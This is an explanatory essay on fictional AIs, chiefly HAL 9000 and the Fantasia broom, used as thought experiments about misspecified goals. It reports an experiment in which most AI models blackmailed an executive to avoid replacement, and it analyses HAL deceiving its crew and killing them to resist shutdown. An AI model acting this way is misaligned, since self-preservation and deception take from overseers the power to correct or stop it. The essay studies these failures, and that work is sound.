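# Fictional AI systems as thought experiments about machines that pursue goals and control their surroundings

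## What does it mean to use a fictional AI as a thought experiment?

Fictional artificial intelligences are the computers and robots of novels, plays and films. Researchers, philosophers and journalists often use them to reason about real machines. The best known is HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and in Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name. Another is Colossus, the American defence computer in a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones. Writers also use the enchanted broom in Walt Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), which carries out an order the way people fear a computer might. They mostly use these figures to discuss machines that pursue a goal somebody gave them and can act on their surroundings.

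*AI systems can easily lie and deceive us* (September 2025), by Armin Alimardani of the law school at Western Sydney University, is a typical case. It begins with the scene in which the astronaut Dave Bowman asks HAL to open the pod bay doors and HAL refuses. In Alimardani's telling, HAL had orders both to assist the crew and to make sure the mission succeeded, and HAL put the mission first once the crew planned to shut it down. He then gives the modern name for this worry, "agentic misalignment", which means that an AI system deliberately does harm to protect its own goals. He goes on to describe an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had AI models manage a company's email. The models found emails showing that the company planned to replace them and that the executive behind the plan was having an affair. Of the 16 models, 12 resorted to blackmail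 in more than half of their trials.

The article spends only a few lines on HAL, using it as a thought experiment, an imagined case that a writer uses to test a claim or to show what follows from certain assumptions. Scientists have used such cases for centuries. Galileo asked his readers to imagine a heavy stone tied to a light one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, and the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. The assumption therefore leads to a contradiction, which readers can see without dropping any stones.

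AI research has a famous example of its own in Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge converses at a distance with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that Turing meant it as a thought experiment, since he never fixed a protocol and kept changing who played which part. Gonçalves also cites the physicist Ernst Mach, who observed that thought experiments often come before physical ones and prepare the way for them. The blackmail study fits Mach's remark rather well. Its company, its emails and its love affair were as invented as HAL's spaceship. What differed was who supplied the ending. Kubrick and Clarke decided what HAL would do, whereas the Anthropic researchers had to run the models and see. (They did narrow the choice, so that a model could either accept its replacement or do something harmful,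 and to that extent they wrote part of the ending too.)

### Goals, objectives and agents

Comparing HAL with a real system takes a few terms. A goal-directed machine chooses its actions by how well it expects them to achieve an objective. The objective, or utility function, is the rule that scores outcomes and so determines what the machine tries to bring about. Take a delivery robot whose objective is the number of parcels it delivers in a day. Suppose the main road gives it an 80% chance of delivering ten parcels and a 20% chance of getting stuck and delivering none, while the back streets let it deliver seven for certain. The average score of each route, with every outcome weighted by its probability, is

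main road: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

back streets: 1.0 × 7 = 7

and the robot takes the main road. This weighted average is the expected utility of an action.

The sum doesn't include pedestrians. If the robot's builders care about pedestrians, they have given it a misspecified goal, an objective that leaves out or distorts something the builders care about. The robot will also keep its battery charged, although the objective doesn't include batteries, because it can't deliver parcels with a flat battery. Charging is an instrumental goal, something the machine pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. The robot receives information through its sensors, such as its cameras, and acts on the world through its actuators, such as its wheels. If somebody has connected the robot to the front door's lock, the door is also an actuator.

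A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools and connected systems. For example, a language model might read a company's inbox, decide what needs an answer and send the replies. Such an agent's sensors and actuators are mostly software. Its objective is harder to locate than the robot's, because nobody writes a scoring rule for "manage the company's email". Someone gives the agent an instruction in English, and the model's training shapes what it does with that instruction. Misalignment is the difference between what the people responsible for a system intend and what the system pursues, whether or not anyone wrote the objective down.

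### Three patterns and three uses

People who write about AI use fiction to illustrate three patterns. The first is pursuing an assigned goal too far. Alimardani uses HAL as an example, because people wanted the goal achieved but not with the harm that resulted. The second is control of connected systems, where the problem is less the goal than what the machine can reach. The obvious example is *Colossus*, whose computer controls missiles. The third is misread intentions, where the machine follows the words of an order but not what the person meant. The broom in *Fantasia* illustrates this, and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was using old tales of magic to make the same point by 1960.

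The patterns overlap. HAL has a mission and also controls doors and air. One can also describe almost any goal pursued too far as a misread intention, because whoever assigned it presumably meant "without killing anyone" and didn't think to say so. The patterns are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. Removing the robot's control of the door lock doesn't clarify its orders, and letting it control the lock may be unwise even when those orders are very clear.

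A story about a fictional AI often only illustrates a point that the writer argues separately. For example, removing HAL from Alimardani's article would leave its experiments and premises intact.

A story can also be an argument in its own right, as Galileo's stones are. Its invented events then have to show that certain assumptions lead to a certain result, or that a general claim has an exception. For example, anyone who holds that a harmless-sounding order always has a harmless outcome has to explain why the story of the broom isn't a counterexample. They may well be able to. The story may depend on a hidden assumption, such as that nobody can interrupt the work, in which case it establishes less than it seemed to. People can debate whether the argument works without asking whether a broom could really carry water.

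The remaining use, and by far the weakest, is as evidence about what will happen, as in the argument that a real machine will probably turn on its crew because HAL did. This is weak evidence because Kubrick and Clarke decided what HAL would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the mistake generalising from fictional evidence.

Writers seldom say how they are using a fictional AI, and they can easily slide from one use to another. Alimardani reports that researchers suspect two causes of the harmful behaviour, a conflict between goals and the threat of a shutdown, and he adds that both were present in the experiments "just like in HAL's case". The comparison works as an illustration, but HAL's behaviour is not further evidence for those causes, because it comes from a screenplay.

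### From *Erewhon* to *HAL's Legacy*

Novelists and scientists have been borrowing from each other on this subject since before there were computers. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve, goes back to the unease of the British Industrial Revolution and to Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator marvels at machines making machines. The English writer Samuel Butler turned this unease into an argument in his 1863 essay *Darwin among the Machines*. He reasoned that people were giving machines more power to regulate themselves every day, that machines would eventually rule the world, and that people should therefore destroy them all. Tim Taylor, who has co-written a book on the history of self-replicating machines, sees Butler's work on the subject as culminating in the novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel,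 a scholar in an imaginary country makes much the same case and convinces his compatriots, who get rid of their machines. Unlike the essay, the novel shows a society acting on the argument.

Butler's machines displace humanity as one species displaces another, without having been assigned goals that they could misread. Worries about machines' goals came later. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) gives a timeline, running to 1993, of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, and the earliest entry for several of them is a story. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) is the entry for machine rules with consequences that nobody wanted, and Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) is the entry for a program that seeks survival and resources as instrumental goals. Muehlhauser describes the old stories in the vocabulary of much later philosophers (he files Williamson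 under "perverse instantiation", a phrase of Nick Bostrom's), so his entries establish that novelists imagined a pattern, but not that they worked out why anyone should expect it. In a comment under the timeline, he also mentioned the remote chance that the old literature would contain a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but it did not contain one.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked under Turing on German naval ciphers during the war, was the scientist who drew most openly on fiction in his own reasoning. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) was prompted by scientific work rather than fiction. In a 1993 interview, published as *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), he credited the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that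 far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that it "is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

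In his next paragraph, Good recalls a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. The story raises an objection to his own argument, which moves from what a machine *could* design to what it *would* design and so assumes that the machine is willing. Good grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can be egotistical. He answers that this one could keep its job by improving itself gradually, adding new equipment until nobody would recognise it, instead of building a successor. Whether or not his answer works, the story has served as an argument, because it exposed a missing premise and Good had to show how to do without it.

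In the same paper, Good describes most of the parts of a goal-directed machine. They include a "sensorium and motorium" for input and output, learning by positive and negative reinforcement, and a "principle of rationality", which is to maximise expected utility while allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes.

Kubrick consulted both Good and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while making *2001*. Minsky's part is better documented. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a 2011 interview for Web of Stories, he recalled that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics, hoping to make much of the film with them. Kubrick then decided that animators were better, and artists drew the flickering displays by hand. He also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky remembered replying that their voices would be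 very good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they said. A more optimistic version appears in a profile of Kubrick from the time of the production, excerpted on the blog Afflictor. In that version, Kubrick asked whether the things he planned for his computers were likely by 2001 and was pleased to learn that they were. The profile is some four decades older than the interview, which Minsky gave knowing how things had turned out.

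Minsky seems to have had little influence on HAL's conduct. In another part of the Web of Stories interview, he said that Kubrick would not tell him the plot and that he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. His most visible contribution was the design of the space pod's hands, which he sketched on the back of an envelope and Kubrick had built exactly as drawn.

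Good's part is harder to establish. Banks prints a photograph of him at the Borehamwood studios during the production. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good* (2009), supposes that his publications made him the obvious man to ask, and archivists at Virginia Tech, where he later taught, write that HAL "presumably" owed much to him. These are reasonable guesses about his influence. The debt is clearer in the novel, where, as the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* points out, Clarke used the names of Good and Minsky to explain how HAL could think. Clarke also wrote that HAL could easily pass Turing's test.

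Researchers later wrote fiction themselves. Minsky wrote a thriller, *The Turing Option* (1992), with Harry Harrison, who had suggested that a novel would bring the ideas in Minsky's *The Society of Mind* to more readers. They planned for Harrison to draft the plot and Minsky to supply the technical material. The novel was thus meant to illustrate an argument Minsky had already published. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good at length and suggested that science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the impact of the idea, because their work required them to write about the future in detail.

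In Clarke's novel, HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1997. To mark the date, David Stork, a researcher in pattern recognition, edited *HAL's Legacy*, a collection in which specialists compared HAL with the computing of their own day and found very uneven progress. According to its opening chapter, engineers could soon build hardware of HAL's size and power, and chess programs already beat all but a few dozen grandmasters. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Speech recognisers could transcribe sounds but struggled with anything that needed common sense. No system came close to HAL's lipreading, the one scene that Clarke himself had thought implausible for 2001. Describing an arbitrary scene in words was a problem of "overwhelming difficulty", probably among the last that computers would master. The contributors agreed that artificial intelligence was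 possible in principle but disagreed about nearly everything else, including why it had not yet been achieved.

The film also missed some developments. Its makers did not foresee that software would become separate from hardware, which is why it shows so many buttons, and Stork later pointed out that they showed no laptops and made HAL as big as a school bus. But Danny Yee (1997), reviewing *HAL's Legacy*, thought that Kubrick and Clarke's failures on intelligence reflected those of the discipline more than their own. If so, *2001* is fairly good evidence of what well-informed people in the 1960s expected of computers. The views of the specialists of 1997 have dated as well, since chatbots now describe photographs and Gonçalves judges that language models have passed Turing's test.

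Most of these comparisons concern HAL's abilities, which researchers can check against real machines. Measures of ability, such as chess ratings, don't assess HAL's conduct. The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closest to addressing that conduct when he asked in his chapter whether HAL could be blamed for killing the crew. He argued that moral responsibility requires higher-order intentionality, roughly the capacity to have beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, and that HAL, as Kubrick and Clarke wrote it, has that capacity.

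## What does HAL do in 2001, and why?

Dennett (2020) recognised in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* that whether HAL deserves blame for killing the crew depends largely on why it killed them. Kubrick left the reason out of his film. Clarke gave one in his novel and a somewhat different one in the sequel, and Kubrick offered another in an interview. People who cite HAL often combine these explanations without noticing, so this section begins with the film alone.

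### The film

The spaceship *Discovery* is carrying five men to Jupiter. Dave Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and three scientists are in hibernation until the ship arrives. HAL runs nearly everything on board. In an interview with the BBC, it declares that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information, and that they are all "foolproof and incapable of error". Bowman and Poole don't know that the real purpose of the voyage is to follow a radio signal that an alien object buried on the Moon has sent towards Jupiter. HAL knows, but Kubrick doesn't reveal this to the audience until HAL has been shut down.

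The trouble starts during a conversation that Filmsite's *2001*, a long synopsis with dialogue, gives in full. HAL asks Bowman whether he is having second thoughts about the mission. It mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon, the tight security, and the odd fact that the three scientists trained separately and came aboard already asleep. Bowman asks whether HAL is working on its report about the crew's psychology. HAL says of course it is, and apologises. A moment later it breaks off to report a fault in the AE-35 unit, which helps keep the ship's antenna pointing at Earth. It predicts that the unit will fail completely within 72 hours.

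Bowman fetches the unit in a pod, one of the ship's small repair craft, and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL calls this puzzling and suggests putting the unit back and letting it fail so that they can trace the cause. Mission Control then reports that results from its own 9000 computer, using the same data, indicate that HAL has made a mistake. When Bowman asks HAL to explain the disagreement, HAL says "it can only be attributable to human error" and claims that such problems always have been.

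The two men shut themselves in a pod, where HAL can't hear them but reads their lips through the window. They agree to put the unit back, as HAL suggested. If it doesn't fail, they will disconnect HAL's higher functions, leave the automatic ones running and continue under the control of a computer on Earth. Bowman points out that nobody has ever disconnected a 9000 and says he isn't sure what HAL would think about it.

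While Poole is outside replacing the unit, HAL takes control of his pod and attacks him with it, and Poole tumbles away with his air line severed. Bowman goes after him in another pod without his helmet. Meanwhile, HAL switches off the life support of the three sleeping scientists. When Bowman returns with Poole's body and asks HAL to open the pod bay doors, HAL says it knows about the plan to disconnect it and refuses: "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock, goes to HAL's memory room and removes the modules one by one. HAL admits to some poor decisions, says it is afraid, and ends by singing "Daisy Bell". Bowman sees a recorded briefing about the purpose of the mission only after this.

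### The novel and the sequel

In Clarke's novel *2001 A Space Odyssey*, the ship goes to Saturn and HAL predicts the fault twice. After the first prediction, Mission Control can find nothing wrong with the AE-35 unit and considers running the ship from Earth for a while. Because HAL is listening, Poole politely describes this to Bowman as "a slight case of hypochondria aboard". When HAL reports that the replacement unit is about to fail as well, Bowman asks whether something is bothering it. HAL pauses for an unusually long time and says that its information processing is perfectly normal. The chief programmer, Dr Simonson, then appears on the screen. He says that the two 9000s on Earth agree with each other and that HAL's error points to "a programming conflict", which Mission Control can resolve only if the crew disconnect HAL. His voice fades out just as he starts to list the steps. HAL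 announces that the AE-35 has failed, as it predicted. Bowman tries to steer the antenna by hand, but a stray control signal seems to be working against him.

In the novel, HAL hears the disconnection order over the radio, so there is no private talk in the pod and no lip-reading. There is also no scene at the pod bay doors, because Bowman never leaves the ship. HAL runs Poole down with a pod at ten miles an hour. Bowman then asks for manual control of the hibernation units to wake all three scientists. HAL objects that he needs only one replacement, then suggests that he may need none, since it can handle the mission by itself. When Bowman threatens to disconnect it, HAL gives way, but it opens the airlocks and lets out the air as Bowman begins to wake his colleagues. The scientists die, and Bowman survives in an emergency shelter with its own oxygen and a spacesuit.

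Clarke also describes HAL's thoughts. LitCharts' *2001*, a study guide, reproduces a passage in which HAL has been brooding for a hundred million miles over the secret it can't share, with a feeling that in a person "would have been called guilt". Dennett quotes more of the same chapter, in which HAL is aware only of a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth" and has begun to make mistakes that it would deny, like a neurotic who can't see his own symptoms. When HAL is threatened with disconnection, it takes this for death because it has no idea of sleep or of waking from it. It decides to defend itself, to "remove the source of his frustrations" and to continue the mission alone, as its orders for an extreme emergency allow.

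In the sequel, *2010* (a novel of 1982 and a film of 1984), HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, works out a slightly different explanation. HAL was built to process information without distortion or concealment, but its superiors ordered it to keep the alien object secret. With the crew dead, HAL could obey both instructions, because it would have nobody left to deceive. In the novel the order came from Heywood Floyd, the official who ran the investigation on the Moon. The film blames the White House instead. In a speech quoted in the *2001* entry of an online survey of computers in film, Chandra says that HAL was told to lie by people who "find it easy to lie", and that it became paranoid because it doesn't know how.

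Readers usually treat the two novels as giving one explanation, and in both the conflict makes HAL something like ill. But they connect the conflict to the killings differently. In the first, HAL makes mistakes, the mistakes lead to a threat, and HAL panics. In the sequel HAL is paranoid, yet killing the crew also solves a badly posed problem. HAL's instructions amount to two rules:

- never conceal information from the crew
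- never reveal the purpose of the mission to the crew

HAL can't keep both rules while it has a crew, but it would keep both automatically if it had none. In Chandra's account, HAL reaches this solution in a disturbed state. A machine could also reach it while working perfectly, without guilt, panic or paranoia.

### Four explanations

Kubrick told the film critic Joseph Gelmis, in an interview conducted in 1968 and 1969 for *The Film Director as Superstar*, that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. He claimed that most advanced computer theorists expected that a machine smarter than people and able to learn from experience would develop emotions, and that such a machine could have a nervous breakdown. He seems to have meant this seriously. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017), a study based on Kubrick's papers, quotes a February 1966 draft,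 apparently by Kubrick himself, that calls HAL "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure".

HAL's boast to the BBC and its talk of human error both fit Kubrick's account, and Mind Matters (2026) also stresses HAL's arrogance in its retelling. Blaming human error isn't absurd. Suppose HAL puts the chance of a mistake by a 9000 at one in a million and the chance of a mistake by a technician at one in a thousand. If exactly one of them has made a mistake, the odds are about a thousand to one that it was the technician. But each test that clears the AE-35 ought to lower those odds, and if HAL puts its own chance of error at zero, no test can lower them. HAL also overlooks that its twin is a 9000 too. Since the two disagree, one of them is wrong, unless somebody gave the twin bad data.

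HAL's offer to put the unit back and let it fail doesn't seem to count against Kubrick's account, in which HAL refuses to accept his error. The test could expose the mistake, but a machine that was sincerely sure of itself would be happy to propose it. Poole makes a similar point when Bowman takes the offer as a sign of integrity, answering that it would be "if he knew he was wrong". A more serious problem for Kubrick's account is that HAL's refusal to accept the error doesn't explain why he made it, so the account needs an earlier cause.

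One possible explanation for HAL's error is Clarke's conflict between truth and concealment. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* mentions that in the film HAL misdiagnoses the antenna unit immediately after asking Bowman about the secrecy. Kubrick and Clarke once planned to make the connection explicit. In their draft of December 1965, available as The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey* (1965), the astronauts ask HAL directly whether the voyage is ordinary exploration, and HAL says yes. Simonson later tells Bowman that HAL was lying under orders, although in everything else it had "reinforced truth programming", and that the conflict produced neurotic symptoms. He guesses that these centred on the link with Earth because HAL blamed Earth for its orders, which would explain why HAL went wrong over an antenna part rather than some other system. "We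 have ordered him to disobey his conscience," he says, though he admits that all this is very speculative.

According to Abrams, Kubrick wrote most of that winter's screenplay, and from November 1967 he cut the narration and most of the explanatory scenes. So the usual contrast between Kubrick's explanation and Clarke's is too simple. Kubrick had the secrecy explanation in his own script, removed it, and then gave Gelmis a different one. He may not have rejected the secrecy explanation, since he removed explanations of nearly everything.

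The finished film only slightly supports the idea that HAL suffers from having to lie. Nobody on screen orders HAL to lie, and HAL passes off its questions as part of a psychology report without visible strain. In the 1965 draft, it lies fluently once the killing has begun, telling Bowman that the pod bay doors failed and that he was lucky to survive. This is hard to reconcile with Chandra's claim that HAL doesn't know how to lie. Still, the idea has appealed to people. *Getting Down to the Truth*, an eWeek column from the start of 2001, treated suffering from lying as a virtue that actual computers lacked, since they would repeat whatever falsehood somebody had last given them.

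Writers on AI safety tend to prefer an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt or nerves. In Alimardani's article, for example, HAL resists disconnection for the sake of the mission, which makes staying switched on an instrumental goal. HAL gives this reason itself at the pod bay doors. The timing of the murders also fits, because HAL harms nobody before it reads the astronauts' lips and learns that they are considering disconnecting it.

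But HAL misreports the unit before anyone considers disconnecting HAL, so this explanation also can't account for the misreport. Filmsite raises the possibility that HAL was conspiring against the astronauts all along. But HAL would then have faked a fault and promptly proposed the test most likely to expose it.

The killings are also a poor way to protect the mission. The sleeping scientists are the survey team, whose work was to begin near Jupiter. The mission could also have continued without HAL. Bowman and Poole were planning to hand over to a computer on Earth, and in the novel Mission Control has studied that arrangement and found it "perfectly satisfactory". HAL must therefore have believed that it would do better alone than the scientists would with help from Earth. In Clarke's novel, HAL expresses roughly that belief when it tells Bowman that its memory can handle all the mission's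 requirements. Kubrick's HAL never says so, and while Bowman is dismantling it, it talks about both its fear and its enthusiasm for the mission. In *2010*, Chandra tells HAL that the crew can escape only by leaving it to be destroyed, and HAL cooperates. HAL should have refused if it simply dreaded disconnection, but it might well have agreed if it wanted to stay on only for the sake of its task and that task was now to save the crew.

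HAL may simply have malfunctioned. Filmsite identifies a possible early symptom in the chess game, where HAL calls a move "Queen to Bishop Three" instead of "Bishop Six" (though this may be the screenwriters' mistake). The twin computer's verdict also suggests a malfunction, because it had the same design and data but reached a different answer, so the problem was probably specific to the computer on the ship. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* reproduces part of a draft in which a second HAL tells Bowman to go ahead with the disconnection because the first has become "dangerously unreliable". The people making the film described the problem differently. In letters quoted by Abrams, Kubrick asked his assistant Roger Caras whether IBM, which was helping with the production, knew that the story was about "a psychotic computer". Caras replied that IBM had no objection as long as nobody connected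 its name with the "equipment failure".

A simple breakdown doesn't explain how well HAL plans. HAL waits until Poole is outside, kills the hibernating crew while Bowman is away, and then shuts Bowman out when he has no helmet. A fault could have changed what HAL wanted or believed and left its planning intact, but we would still need the other explanations to say what it came to want or believe.

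| Explanation | Kind of AI failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| HAL can't accept its own mistake (Kubrick) | Overconfidence: the system puts evidence against it down to other people's errors | Build it to doubt itself, and let an independent check overrule it |
| HAL must be truthful and must also conceal (Clarke) | Conflicting instructions with no order of priority | Rank the instructions, and let the system say that it can't discuss something |
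| HAL protects the mission (AI safety writers) | Misspecified goal, with staying switched on as an instrumental goal | Give it no reason to resist shutdown, and keep the switch out of its reach |
| HAL breaks down | Hardware or software fault | Test it, compare it with identical machines, repair it |

A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. Comparing HAL with an identical machine is a good way to catch a damaged circuit, but if the twin also had HAL's orders, it might develop the same conflict and agree with HAL. Self-doubt would have helped with the antenna but might not have saved the crew, because a machine that doubted itself could doubt the astronauts even more. In the film, the twin does catch the mistake during the first crisis, and the deaths follow because HAL finds out what the astronauts plan to do about it.

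### Dennett's defence of HAL

Dennett begins with a 1981 Philadelphia newspaper report that a malfunctioning robot arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan had pushed a repairman into a milling machine, which crushed him. Machines kill workers every day, and Dennett thinks this accident made the news so far away because readers imagined that a robot might have meant to do it. The legal term for a guilty mind is *mens rea*. On the definition he uses, a person can have one through purpose, belief or negligence. The definition doesn't require feelings, so a killer who feels nothing is no less guilty.

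Dennett then asks whether a computer can have purposes and beliefs. He calls something an intentional system if people can predict and explain what it does by attributing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. Deep Blue was an intentional system in this sense. In the first game of its 1996 match with Kasparov, it took a stray pawn while he was attacking its king, because it had calculated that it had time. Its designers didn't find that move and wouldn't have dared to play it, so Dennett gives Deep Blue the credit. But he doesn't think Deep Blue could be blamed for anything, since it could only play chess and had no way to cheat.

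A machine that could do wrong would have to act in the wider world, and Dennett argues that to cope there it would have to monitor its own thinking. It would then have the higher-order intentionality that he considers necessary for moral responsibility. He finds signs of this in HAL's lines. When HAL remarks that it has never seen anything quite like the AE-35 result, it is recognising that the result is new to it, which is more than just reacting to it. When it says that it can't put the rumours out of its mind, it is describing its own thoughts. Its declaration of enthusiasm for the mission might be sincere or a desperate ploy, and Dennett points out that anything able to mean such a statement could also say it without meaning it.

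A moral agent must also know enough about human life to understand what it is doing to people. Dennett thought that a machine could acquire this knowledge in practice only through years of learning in a body, and he put his money on Cog, a humanoid robot then under construction at MIT. In principle, he allowed, programmers could write the same knowledge directly into a machine without a body. (Developers have since given language models a good deal of it by training them on text.)

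If HAL can be guilty, it can also have an excuse, and Dennett considers insanity, brainwashing and duress. HAL could be insane without having human feelings, because its designers could have given it states that function like emotions by redirecting its attention and changing its priorities. A blown fuse or the strain of the mission could have disrupted those states, and HAL, like a person, would then bear less responsibility.

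Dennett asks whether HAL was brainwashed, because Clarke writes that its makers trained it for its mission. His test is whether an agent can still think for itself by responding to reasons and new evidence. The only sign he sees that HAL can't is its mistake, which he considers the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL is a heuristic program, which saves time by leaving some possibilities unexamined, and any such program will sometimes be wrong. He quotes Turing's remark that a machine people expect to be infallible can't also be intelligent.

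However, HAL's reaction to evidence that it was wrong supports this excuse better than the mistake itself does. Neither the results of Bowman's tests nor the verdict of its twin changes its mind. This is the failure to respond to evidence that Dennett's test is meant to detect, and it is also what Kubrick said was wrong with HAL. If HAL's makers trained it to believe in its own perfection, they share the blame.

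A rational agent can plead duress if it had an overwhelming reason to do harm, as when someone kills in self-defence. If he were HAL's lawyer, Dennett would argue that Bowman committed assault by putting HAL into a coma against its will. It wasn't murder, because Bowman didn't smash the memory modules he removed, so somebody could have put them back. But HAL may not have known this, and its trainers should have told it. Dennett adds that HAL may have believed that its disconnection would endanger the whole mission. It would then have been in the position of a person who puts a cause above everything else, and Dennett asks what he would do in that position.

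This is a good defence to the killing of Poole, who had agreed to the disconnection, but not to the killing of the three sleeping scientists, who had threatened nobody. Dennett doesn't discuss them. He also takes most of HAL's conversation from the film but its dread of unconsciousness from Clarke's narration, so his HAL combines two versions of the character. The excuse of insanity requires a breakdown, brainwashing requires something wrong in HAL's training, and duress requires a sane machine that was afraid or devoted to its mission, so a court would have to establish what happened before it could choose between them.

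### Choosing a reading

Nobody can read HAL's logs or run it again, as investigators can with a real system after an accident. Some questions about HAL have no answer because Kubrick and Clarke never decided them, and where the two decided differently, neither version is the true one. Kubrick wanted this ambiguity, and told *Playboy* in 1968, in a passage Abrams quotes, that he didn't want to "spell out a verbal road map" for the film. Abrams reads HAL as, among other things, an overbearing Jewish mother and an extension of Dr Strangelove.

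A writer who says "HAL shows that..." has chosen a reading and should say which. "HAL shows that machines will resist being switched off" depends on taking HAL at its word at the pod bay doors and disregarding its earlier mistake. "HAL shows that we shouldn't give machines contradictory orders" depends on the novels, and someone who has only seen the film could fairly reply that they never heard anyone give HAL such orders. "HAL shows that machines should know their limits" relies mainly on Kubrick's interview. Each reading also requires assumptions. For the AI safety reading, HAL has to care about the mission, expect to carry it out better alone, and have no other goal, such as keeping the crew alive, that outweighs it. People can ask, without mentioning HAL, whether a real machine would meet those conditions.

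## What do stories of literal obedience show about misread intentions?

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), which Disney adapted in *Fantasia*, a sorcerer goes out and leaves his apprentice to fill a water barrel. The boy uses his master's magic to make a broom fetch the water, but he can't remember the words that would stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, which only gives him two brooms, and the house is filling with water when the sorcerer comes home. People still argue about why HAL killed its crew, but the broom has no hidden motive. It does what the boy asked, so the trouble must lie in the order itself or in his inability to take it back.

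### Wiener's two warnings

Norbert Wiener worried about both. He used the story in a December 1959 lecture in Chicago, which *Science* published in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He was arguing against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it, and that people will therefore always control it. His counterexample was a checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors its programmer had chosen, such as captured pieces and freedom of movement. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat him.

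Even a machine no cleverer than its owner can act faster than the owner can correct it. Wiener compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. Likewise, an owner may have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it. If a program runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The sorcerer's apprentice illustrated this point about speed, because he might have drowned if he'd needed to search his master's books for the spell.

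Wiener also worried that people might give a machine the wrong goal. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would help to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Programmers would have to train such a machine on war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it on. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might pursue a victory on points that destroyed the country.

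He warned that if people start a machine that they can't interfere with in time, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A factory becomes ruinous when it both runs too fast to correct and has a bad target. If it runs slowly, a bad target is only a nuisance, because the owner can look in the warehouse on Friday and change it. Even a fast factory needs much less watching if its target takes account of sales.

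Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), explained that people rarely notice how badly they specify what they want because they normally get it in stages. They compare each stage with what they expected and turn back if they don't like it, so the feedback "goes through us". A machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished removes this protection. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless he could take over with a handle. He also doubted that failsafe devices would be enough. An engineer can design a pump to fail by emptying itself instead of exploding, but only after recognising that it might explode.

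In both works, Wiener supported the point about goals with other tales of magic, some of which fit better than others. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a jar and frees a genie that has sworn to kill whoever lets it out. The genie is hostile rather than literal-minded, so careful wording would not have helped the fisherman, who survives by flattering it back into the jar. "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, fits better. A couple wish on a magic paw for £200, and a man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. Wiener comments that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". A wish for money that doesn't specify that the son must live can be granted whether he lives or dies.

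But a wish-granter that was merely indifferent to the son would have no reason to kill him, and most ways of getting £200 would not harm him. Jacobs chose a terrible one because he was writing a horror story. The tale shows that a wish can leave out something important. To expect disaster from a real machine, we also need a reason to think it will tend toward outcomes where the omission causes harm.

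### The objective that Mickey wrote

Nate Soares tried to supply that reason in a 2017 talk at Google, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares was the executive director of MIRI, a non-profit that studies how to point very capable AI systems at the goals their operators intend. He has told the science magazine Nautilus that the broom illustrates the danger much better than the Terminator, because it does its task "all too well" rather than rebelling or acquiring a will of its own.

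In the talk, Soares imagines Mickey as a programmer who gives the broom this objective:

cauldron full: 1

cauldron empty: 0

Mickey then writes a program that looks through the actions open to the broom, predicts the expected score of each, and picks one that scores highly. (It needn't be the very best, since the broom won't have time to consider every action.) Mickey's own scoring rule, if he could write it down, would be much longer. Soares suggests how it might begin:

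- 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty
- −10 if the workshop floods
- +0.2 if the result is funny
- −1,000,000 if somebody dies

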